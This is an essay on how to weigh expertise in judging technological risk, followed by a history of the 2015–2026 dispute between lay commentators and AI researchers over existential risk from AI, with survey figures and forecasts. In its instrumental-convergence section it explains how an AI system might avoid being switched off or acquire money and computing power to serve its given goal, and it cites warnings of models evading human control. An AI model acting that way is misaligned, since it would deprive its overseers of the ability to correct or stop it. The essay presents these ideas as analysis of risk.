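# Domain expertise in judging technological risk, and the credibility of lay commentators on AI risk

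## What a judgement about a technology's risk requires

Domain expertise is knowledge and skill gained through sustained work on a subject. Governments, courts and patients rely on it to decide whether a drug, a reactor or an aircraft is safe enough, because few of them can check the facts themselves. The people who have issued warnings and reassurances about artificial intelligence (AI) are unusually varied. They include machine-learning researchers, who build computer systems that learn from data, as well as forecasters, philosophers, physicists, novelists, self-taught theorists and employees of the companies that sell AI systems. Several of these are lay commentators, people who publish judgements on a subject in which they have neither professional training nor a research record. Part of the debate is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's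 prospects.

Suppose a novelist writes that the fear of AI is misplaced, a professor of computer science puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten, and an engineer at an AI company says that colleagues are ignoring obvious dangers. A reader with no training in the subject has to decide how much weight to give each. Ranking the three by how much they know about computers works if they disagree about computers, but it is close to useless if they disagree about how a government would behave in an emergency.

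### The claims inside a risk judgement

A statement such as "advanced AI is dangerous" depends on at least five kinds of claim: what the systems do now, what they will do later, how harm would follow, how institutions would respond, and what people ought to do about it.

The people who build and test present AI systems are usually the best qualified to judge claims about them. A machine-learning researcher knows which failures are common and which impressive demonstrations fail when someone rewords the question. Predicting what the systems will do in five or twenty years requires the same knowledge, as well as data on past trends and some skill at forecasting, which engineering work alone does not teach. The expertise needed to judge how AI could cause harm depends on how the harm would happen. A virologist can say how hard it is to turn a design for a pathogen into a working weapon, and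 a computer security specialist can judge an attack on a power grid. No profession has long experience with the scenario in which an AI system pursues aims of its own against its makers' wishes. Political scientists, historians and people who have managed emergencies have the relevant expertise to judge whether firms, regulators and armies would notice trouble and stop it. What people ought to do depends on values as well as facts, since someone has to decide how much danger to accept for how much benefit. Technical training cannot settle that question, though moral philosophers can make the argument about it more careful.

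The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or techniques from two or more fields. One of his examples is the cause of the Cretaceous–Paleogene extinction, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. An expert in one field can stay within their expertise by answering only a sub-question, or by making a conditional claim, such as "if another field shows that p is true, then q follows". Most public statements about AI risk instead answer the whole question unconditionally.

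Some arithmetic shows what hangs on this. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a catastrophe needs three things to happen: developers build a system with some dangerous capability (probability 0.5), the system then acts harmfully (0.2), and nobody contains the harm in time (0.1). Each later figure assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Then:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

If a machine-learning specialist convinces everyone that the capability is much more likely than they thought, the first factor rises to 0.9 and the total to 1.8%. Even if the capability were certain, the total would be only 2%. If someone who studies government persuades people that containment is as likely to fail as to succeed, the last factor rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the total becomes 5%. Two people can therefore agree on every forecast of capability and still differ fivefold about the risk, and an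 expert on the first factor may do nothing to settle their main disagreement. In real cases the factors are harder to separate, because someone who knows how a system fails usually knows something about how to stop it. But a reader who hears "1%" and "5%" still needs to know which factor the two speakers dispute before comparing their credentials.

### What experience adds

Domain experts know how a technology works and what constrains it, so they can rule out frightening or comforting stories that sound plausible to outsiders. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defined an expert as someone with an extensive fund of true beliefs about a domain and the skills to apply them to new questions. An expert in this sense also knows the state of the evidence and what other prominent workers in the field think of it. A clever newcomer usually lacks this knowledge, and so may spend months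 on an objection that specialists answered long ago.

Much skill is also tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot put it into words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) collects the standard examples. Chess masters remember an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which let them see a good move without working through the alternatives. In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues found that commanders of firefighting companies usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if they thought it would work. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Interviewers eventually identified the cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature,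 and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. An outsider who had read everything in print would have missed the unpublished cues and might have misread the ones that are reversed in infants.

Working in a field also exposes a person's mistakes to people who can find them. A referee or rival will point out what a physicist has overlooked, while an essayist hears mostly from readers, who may be no better than the essayist at spotting errors.

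### When experience yields good judgement

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuitive judgement, since Kahneman had spent much of his career showing where it fails and Klein where it succeeds, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition develops under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues to what will happen, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. A burning building, for example, gives signs before it collapses. By contrast, they judged the future price of individual shares and long-run political events to be close to impossible to predict.

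Kahneman and Klein supported their view with a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which sorted professions by how well their experienced members judge. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they judged some things well and others poorly. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. An auditor, for example, may be reliable on accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. Neither the professional nor the onlooker can easily tell where the skill ends. Confidence is no guide, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if they have little of it.

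Kahneman and Klein did not discuss AI, but rare catastrophes fail both of their conditions. Nobody has lived through a series of AI catastrophes and learned the warning signs, as a fire commander can by attending many fires. Feedback is also nearly absent. Ten years without a catastrophe would be expected if the technology were safe, but would also be quite likely if it were dangerous and people had been lucky. AI systems change between generations, so a regularity that an engineer learned on one may not hold for the next. In some settings, people even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

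Simple statistical rules need a body of similar cases and stable conditions, and an unprecedented disaster in a fast-changing technology provides neither. Elsewhere, such rules often beat professionals when cues are weak. A review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that the rules did better in 63, equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Without a usable rule, people judging the risk of such a disaster have to rely on explicit argument that others can check step by step, and on feedback for the parts of the judgement where it exists. An engineer who tests a model every day quickly learns what it does now, and can become very good at judging that, but gets no such feedback about how parliaments will respond.

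The philosopher Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts suffer from much the same biases. This is too sweeping, because experts' judgements are more reliable in some fields, such as grain inspection, than in others, such as stockbroking. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

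### Relevant knowledge without credentials

People with no degree in a subject can also get good feedback on their judgements about it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. They started from the experience of sociologists like themselves. A sociologist who studies physicists arrives knowing no physics and after enough time can hold an interesting conversation about it, but hardly ever joins in the research.

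Their main example of contributory expertise without credentials is the hill sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England. *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne's 1992 study, drew on long interviews with them. In May 1986 thunderstorms rained radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the Cumbrian hills. Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, with assurances that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks it extended the ban indefinitely, though over a smaller area. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restriction when Wynne wrote.

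The scientists had made a specialist's mistake by applying sound knowledge to a place where it did not hold. Their model came from alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile and keeps passing from the soil into the grass and then into the lambs.

The farmers knew their sheep and their land, though they had no special knowledge of caesium. The scientists planned to test whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would help by spreading it on hillside plots and fencing sheep in on them. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which is so scarce that one farmer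 said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Families passed this farming knowledge on by word of mouth and apprenticeship, so officials could not have looked it up in a document.

Collins and Evans conclude that combining two bodies of knowledge requires only one side to learn the other's language. The farmers did not need to master radioecology as long as the scientists acquired enough interactional expertise to understand what the farmers told them, which the scientists seemed reluctant to do. By the same reasoning, a nurse or a teacher who uses an AI system every day may know things about its failures that its developers do not.

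Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms and say that such knowledge belongs to small specialist groups, not to the public at large. Experience alone is not enough, since a person can have decades of experience at lying in bed or drawing up horoscopes and still have nothing to contribute to a technical decision. In a later summary of the paper, they presented the theory as an argument against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

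The farmers' expertise also had limits. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex next door. Officials insisted that the ratio of two caesium isotopes showed it came from Chernobyl, but later conceded that only about half of it did. The rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield, so the farmers' suspicion had some basis. But one farmer's evidence was that steam from the cooling towers met the hills where the readings were highest, and several others, when Wynne asked for their reasons, talked about official secrecy after the 1957 fire. They were experts on sheep, but on isotopes they were laymen judging experts by past conduct, which is reasonable but different from assessing the isotope evidence.

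Collins and Evans also describe an ability to translate between groups of specialists. It requires interactional expertise in each group's field, plus skills they associate with journalists, teachers, novelists and playwrights. A short-story writer who also publishes essays on AI, such as Ted Chiang, could have this ability without having trained a model, but would first have to show the interactional expertise.

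### Experts outside their own field

The scientists in Cumbria went beyond their expertise by accident. Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence. His leading case is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his activism against atomic weapons, and then asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers ran studies and did not find these effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and carelessness. His prizes made the problem worse by giving people a reason to believe him.

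A trespasser can offer three defences, and Ballantyne thinks each of them seldom works. The first is that the other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question. This is a fair claim about astrology, but an outsider is badly placed to make it about an active science. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, but then it is hard to explain why the other specialists are still arguing about it. The third and most common is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the other field. Skills do sometimes carry over. In an experiment of 1908, repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But the task at the new depth was nearly the same. Transfer between distant fields is harder, people who fail at it often believe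 they have succeeded, and a trespasser with the right skills may still lack the evidence.

A judgement of AI risk covers so many fields that nearly everyone who makes one trespasses, meaning that they judge matters outside their expertise. A physicist trespasses when writing about machine learning, and so does a machine-learning professor when predicting how a legislature will act, though the professor's trespass is harder to notice. A rule against trespassing would exclude nearly everyone from the discussion. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided the trespasser knows how and to whom to defer. This includes taking very seriously the opinions and the shape of the debate in the other field. Readers can check whether a commentator mentions the best-known objection to his own view. If he never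 does, he has probably not met Levy and Varley's condition.

### Choosing between two experts

Goldman considers the harder case of a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other and cannot judge the subject directly. He lists five kinds of evidence about the two that the novice might use: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their past records.

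Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually cannot check the premises that matter. The novice can still notice whether one side answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of superior knowledge, but warns that a well-coached speaker can imitate it. A novice who relies on credentials has to judge the institutions that award them instead.

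Agreement carries weight only to the extent that the people who agree got there separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim when it is true as when it is false. A reader who starts at even odds should move to 4 to 1 after hearing that expert, or 80%. A second expert who is equally reliable and reached the view independently multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, about 94%. In general the second expert, Y, multiplies the odds by

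P(Y agrees | X believes the claim, claim true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X believes the claim, claim false)

where X is the first expert. If Y simply repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A thousand such followers add nothing. Goldman shows that the same holds for a follower who agrees only some of the time, as long as agreement is no likelier when the claim is true. Before counting the signatures on an open letter about AI, then, a reader would want to know how many of the signatories had worked through the question for themselves.

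Interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares, such as an interest in its own funding, is much harder for a novice to detect.

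Goldman thinks past records may be a novice's best source of evidence about who is an expert. A novice cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. If someone's claims repeatedly prove true once outsiders can check them, outsiders may infer that the person has real expertise without acquiring any themselves. Goldman admits that novices seldom have such records to hand. A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expresses doubt that assessing the people who testify will reliably lead a novice to a better justified judgement. The difficulty is greater for AI, because a prediction of catastrophe can be checked only once the catastrophe has happened.

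### Keeping score

Comparing records takes a measure. A forecaster has good calibration when stated probabilities match how often the events happen: of all the events she puts at 70%, about 70% occur. That is not sufficient, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every single day will be well calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that tell the days apart. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives 80% to each of two events, of which only the first happens:

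First event: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; second event: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Brier score: (0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 2 = 0.34

Answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25, so the extra confidence made the score worse here. Superforecasters, who are usually generalists, are identified by their accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

Good forecasters generally start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened before, but professionals tend to overlook it. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1954 review in which the psychologist Paul Meehl examined about twenty studies comparing human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, and Meehl attributed this partly to the clinicians' neglect of base rates. With AI, it is hard to decide which events to count. The record of earlier technologies suggests a low base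 rate, and the record of species that met a more capable competitor suggests a much higher one. Neither is obviously the right comparison, and the choice between them can affect the estimate more than all the reasoning that follows.

Scoring also works poorly on the question people most want answered. If the period passes without a catastrophe, the two readers who put the risk at 1% and 5% will have Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0025. The outcome was almost equally likely on either view (0.99 against 0.95), so it should shift an onlooker's odds between them by only about 4%. The first factor in the chain is a better test. If one reader gave a probability of 0.9 to a capability arriving by a certain year and the other gave 0.5, anyone can check after that year whether it arrived.

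## Gates, Hawking and Musk against the AI researchers, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015 a Reddit user asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how great a threat superintelligence posed. Superintelligence means a machine that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. Gates replied that he was concerned and did not understand why some people were not. The cosmologist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had recently given similar warnings. None of the three had done research in AI, and their critics responded by asking AI researchers for their views.

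### The appeal to "genuine" researchers

The journalist Erik Sofge replied to Gates within days, in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He had sent questions to Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, Yoshua Bengio, head of a machine-learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, and the two founders of Vicarious, an AI start-up. LeCun and Bengio had pioneered deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, on which today's leading AI systems rely. Musk had invested in Vicarious to keep an eye on the technology, and had said that the leading AI companies were taking great steps to ensure safety, but Sofge found that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence. He concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence taking them by surprise, "now or in the future",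 and asked why anyone should let Gates's unsupported comments convince them otherwise.

Sofge's method was better than his conclusion. He chose his researchers for their work on machine learning, without regard to opinions they had already published, and said that he ran their answers with little or no editing. But four people are a small sample of a field, and two of them ran the same company. LeCun and Bengio had also worked together for years, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers. Sofge's conclusion also went further than his sources did. By his own account, the common thread in their answers was that superintelligence was a long way off, which supports the "not now" in his conclusion much better than the "or in the future".

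Ramez Naam made a similar case in a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He observed that Gates, Hawking and Musk were not AI researchers and asked what actual researchers thought, quoting LeCun and Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu. Naam, a science-fiction novelist who had spent 13 years at Microsoft, was not an AI researcher either. A layman can still report what specialists think if he does so fairly, but Naam quoted the ones who were not worried.

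### Alexander's counter-list

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied in May 2015 with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He listed ten eminent living researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk from AI or about a coming "singularity", a point at which machines outpace human thought. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had written that capable systems with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems". David McAllester, who had influenced the algorithms of the chess computer Deep Blue, thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves and considered this incredibly dangerous. Richard Sutton, who discovered one of the main methods of reinforcement learning (training by reward), expected AI systems that "will not be under our control".

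Alexander added two dead pioneers of computing, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Turing had expected machines to take control at some stage. Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for a rapid gain in AI capability from AI systems improving AI systems. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

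Alexander picked his names for their opinions, so the list cannot show what share of researchers agreed with them. It was still enough to refute Sofge's claim that genuine researchers are not worried, because several on the list were. Not everyone on it was alarmed, however. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

One forecast on Alexander's list can now be partly checked. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had predicted a boom in AI around 2020, a decade of rapid progress after it, and human-level AI in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". The boom came roughly on time, and people disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, much as he predicted. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of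 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. In it, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed. Legg's forecast has done better than the assurances that there was plenty of time. But he is one of ten people Alexander chose for their views, and predicting that many people wouldn't accept that human-level AI had arrived made that part of the forecast hard to refute.

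Alexander also argued that the two camps hardly disagreed. LeCun thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, yet wanted AI ethics panels like the bioethics panels of the 1970s. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom the press often quoted as a voice of calm, said that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander noted that several people who worried about AI expected advanced AI later than the average researcher did, so the dispute was mainly about when to start preparing. He conceded one serious disagreement, over whether AI might advance too suddenly for anyone to prepare once the advance began.

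### What the quoted researchers were competent to say

In 2015 LeCun and Bengio could say with authority what their systems did. A heading in Sofge's article quotes a researcher's view that even the intelligence of a mouse was out of reach in the near future, and nobody outside the field was well placed to contradict it. But any claim about how long that would remain true was a forecast. Russell liked to recall a famous failed forecast, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford confidently stated that nobody would ever feasibly extract atomic energy, less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilárd conceived the nuclear chain reaction. One hand-picked example doesn't show how often experts fail in this way, but it does show that someone who knows a subject better than almost anyone can still do so.

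Few machine-learning researchers had studied how harm could follow. Naam had quoted an expert who dismissed the danger because "smart computers won't create their own goals". Alexander replied that anyone who had read Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote a 2014 book on superintelligence, would know that this was exactly the problem.

Much of Bostrom's case relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objectives are. Suppose engineers build a system to reduce a company's electricity bill. It cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so if it can work that out, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same reasoning applies to a system that proves theorems or sells shoes. It also gives these systems a reason to acquire money and computing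 power, which help with almost any aim. Steve Omohundro, who is also on Alexander's list, made an early version of the argument in his paper *The Basic AI Drives*.

The argument assumes a system that pursues an aim consistently and can reason about its own situation. One can fairly doubt that a given AI system fits that description, and in 2015 none did. But the expert's remark misses the argument, which only requires a machine to adopt goals that serve the one it was given. A person could be outstanding at training neural networks and never have come across this reasoning. Alexander suspected, without data, that many researchers had not. He wrote that he saw less evidence than he would like that most researchers with opinions understood the work on the subject.

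### The 2016 exchange over surveys

Competing lists could not show how common each view was, so both sides turned to surveys. Müller and Bostrom had questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). According to Alexander, the respondents on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and expected superintelligence to follow within thirty years. He admitted that people who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to reply.

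Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the survey's sample was the problem. Two of the four groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general intelligence, and only 29 of the 170 replies came from a list of the hundred most-cited authors in AI. In September 2016 he published his own survey in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had asked the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an elected group of senior researchers, when superintelligence would arrive. Eighty of 193 answered, of whom 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never".

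Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but had drawn a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so under Etzioni's headline he counted as unworried, although he was one of the best-known people worried about AI. Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger directly, and more than half of their respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

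Etzioni's criticism of the sample was reasonable, and his own respondents were more eminent. But Dafoe and Russell were right about what his survey showed. A reader who knew no computer science could have spotted Etzioni's mistake by comparing the survey question with the headline.

### Bengio, LeCun and Naam since then

In 2015 LeCun cited Bengio for the view that "we have quite a bit of time", but Bengio has since changed his mind. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, who had just left Google. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that dangerous models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". In a talk, Bengio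 said that he and others had expected AI to take "decades or centuries" and that it might now take only a few years. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research on advanced AI, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views.

Bengio's change of mind exposes the weak part of the 2015 reassurance, its forecast of timing, which by his own account was wrong. It does not prove that his current view is right, but any of Sofge's readers who trusted him in 2015 because he built learning systems have the same reason to listen to him today.

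LeCun drew the opposite conclusion from Bengio and Hinton. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites him as putting the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero. Yet the three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Their disagreement is unlikely to come from one side knowing less about the technology. It must come from something else, such as different views of how future systems will work or how well people will control them.

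Naam returned to the subject in September 2026 with an essay called *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* This time he argued from measurements rather than from eminent names. He reasoned that if AI systems were rapidly taking over the work of improving AI, the data should show it. On his reading, the data showed no such effect, and results on real research tasks from inside OpenAI were flat. It matters much less here than it did in 2015 that he is a novelist, because anyone can check his reading against the same figures.

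Others have read similar evidence differently. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd looked at benchmark results, company revenue, the price of computing power and researchers' productivity. He cited the research group Epoch AI, which combines 37 benchmarks into one index and believes that a faster trend began in early 2024. But he judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, though not yet enough to cause a large acceleration, which is close to Naam's position. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that the rate of improvement is accelerating, and cites the growing length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. Anthropic has evidence that outsiders do not, but it also has a commercial interest because it sells AI models.

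Part of this quarrel is about what an explosion would look like in its early stages. Steady doubling is very fast growth, but an explosion requires the doublings themselves to come faster and faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the length of task AI systems can manage doubles every four months. It grows 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two. Now suppose that AI helps a little with its own development, so that each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

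4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never reaches 40 months, however large n becomes, so in theory an unlimited number of doublings fits into that time. In practice, something would limit the growth first, perhaps the supply of chips. After one year, the runaway curve has grown only about 10-fold, compared with 8-fold for the steady one, and noisy measurements could easily hide the difference. After two years, it has grown about 415-fold, compared with 64-fold, and the difference would be obvious.

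Naam's evidence therefore counts heavily against the claim that an explosion was well under way by September 2026, but only slightly against the claim that a slow one had begun. Flat results on research tasks are stronger evidence than an unchanged trend, because they measure performance on the work that AI would have to take over. But they come from one company's tasks, and scores on a difficult task can stay low until systems can complete all of its steps. His argument also applies to only one route to danger. Someone can fear that terrorists will misuse AI, for instance, without expecting an explosion.

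AI researchers disagree about this too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies were. Company staff may know more, or they may have absorbed their employers' expectations. Outsiders may find it increasingly hard to tell which, since 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for internal use.

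### What thousands of researchers answered

The quarrel started with the claim that real AI researchers are not worried. This is a claim about researchers as a group, and it can now be tested better than it could in 2015. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at the leading AI conferences and journals four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest survey, which the project carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

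The main question on timing is when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is when machines could fully automate every occupation. The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each.

| Wave | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
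| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two milestones should arrive at about the same time, because machines that beat people at every task could do every job. In the newest wave, however, the answers are 56 years apart. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, notes that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Between 2016 and 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the date for "every task" moved by 19 years. Asking about every job instead of every task moved the answer about three times as far. The dates are poor guides to when either milestone will arrive, but the direction of change is more informative, since both dates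 moved earlier in each of the last two waves.

The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023 the median answer was 5%. In their peer-reviewed paper on that wave, Korzekwa and colleagues report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the newest wave the median was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These figures include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, though headlines sometimes imply that they cover extinction alone.

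Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to an earlier wave of the survey, arguing that framing the question around extinction promotes the idea. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey put similar outcomes to respondents in four different wordings, and in 2023 three of these produced a median of 5% and one of 10%. The risk answers are thus much steadier than the dates, but they are not fully coherent. The wording that produced 10% asked only about catastrophe through a human inability to control AI, which cannot be likelier than catastrophe caused by AI in any way. The figures look more like rough expressions of "unlikely, though I would not rule it out" than the results of a calculation.

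Another study that Portfolio describes gives some support to Scientific American's objection. When more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Most of these researchers evidently don't think of extinction unprompted. That is compatible with their giving it a 10% chance when asked, since people can worry mostly about one risk and still take another seriously.

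Non-response is a more serious weakness. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people for the newest wave, and about 10% replied. If everyone who did not reply would have given a figure below 10%, the share at 10% or above would fall from 51% of those who answered to about 4% of those invited. That is unlikely, and Korzekwa and colleagues found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But such a check can compare only traits known for everyone invited, and fear of AI is not one of them. The sample also probably includes too few staff of the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

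Other surveys have reached different kinds of experts and used different definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Its examples of catastrophe include a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, which a single hurricane can cause, so its results are less alarming than they seem beside the AI Impacts figures. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. The highest answers, 60% to 80%, came from three professors of mathematics, who may have been epistemic trespassers. Some respondents thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and others thought too little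 was known to give any number.

The surveys don't establish that the risk is 10%. The respondents have no record of successful predictions about catastrophes, and AI Impacts itself warns that the accuracy of expert opinion is uncertain here. But the surveys do rule out citing "the researchers" as a single authority for calm, as Sofge did. They also show that researchers disagree on what to do. When asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents to the newest survey chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

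### Whether the unworried know less

Ten years after Alexander said he suspected that researchers had not read the arguments, Field tested the idea. He invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics. About ten were safety researchers, most of whom he had reached through an AI safety fellowship programme in which he also took part. He asked participants how well they knew certain terms, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and whether a short reading changed their minds.

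Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and among academics the figure was 70%. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) A third had at most heard of the "AI alignment problem", the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.

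The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The overall relationship is weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means that about 5% of the variation in one answer is associated with the other.

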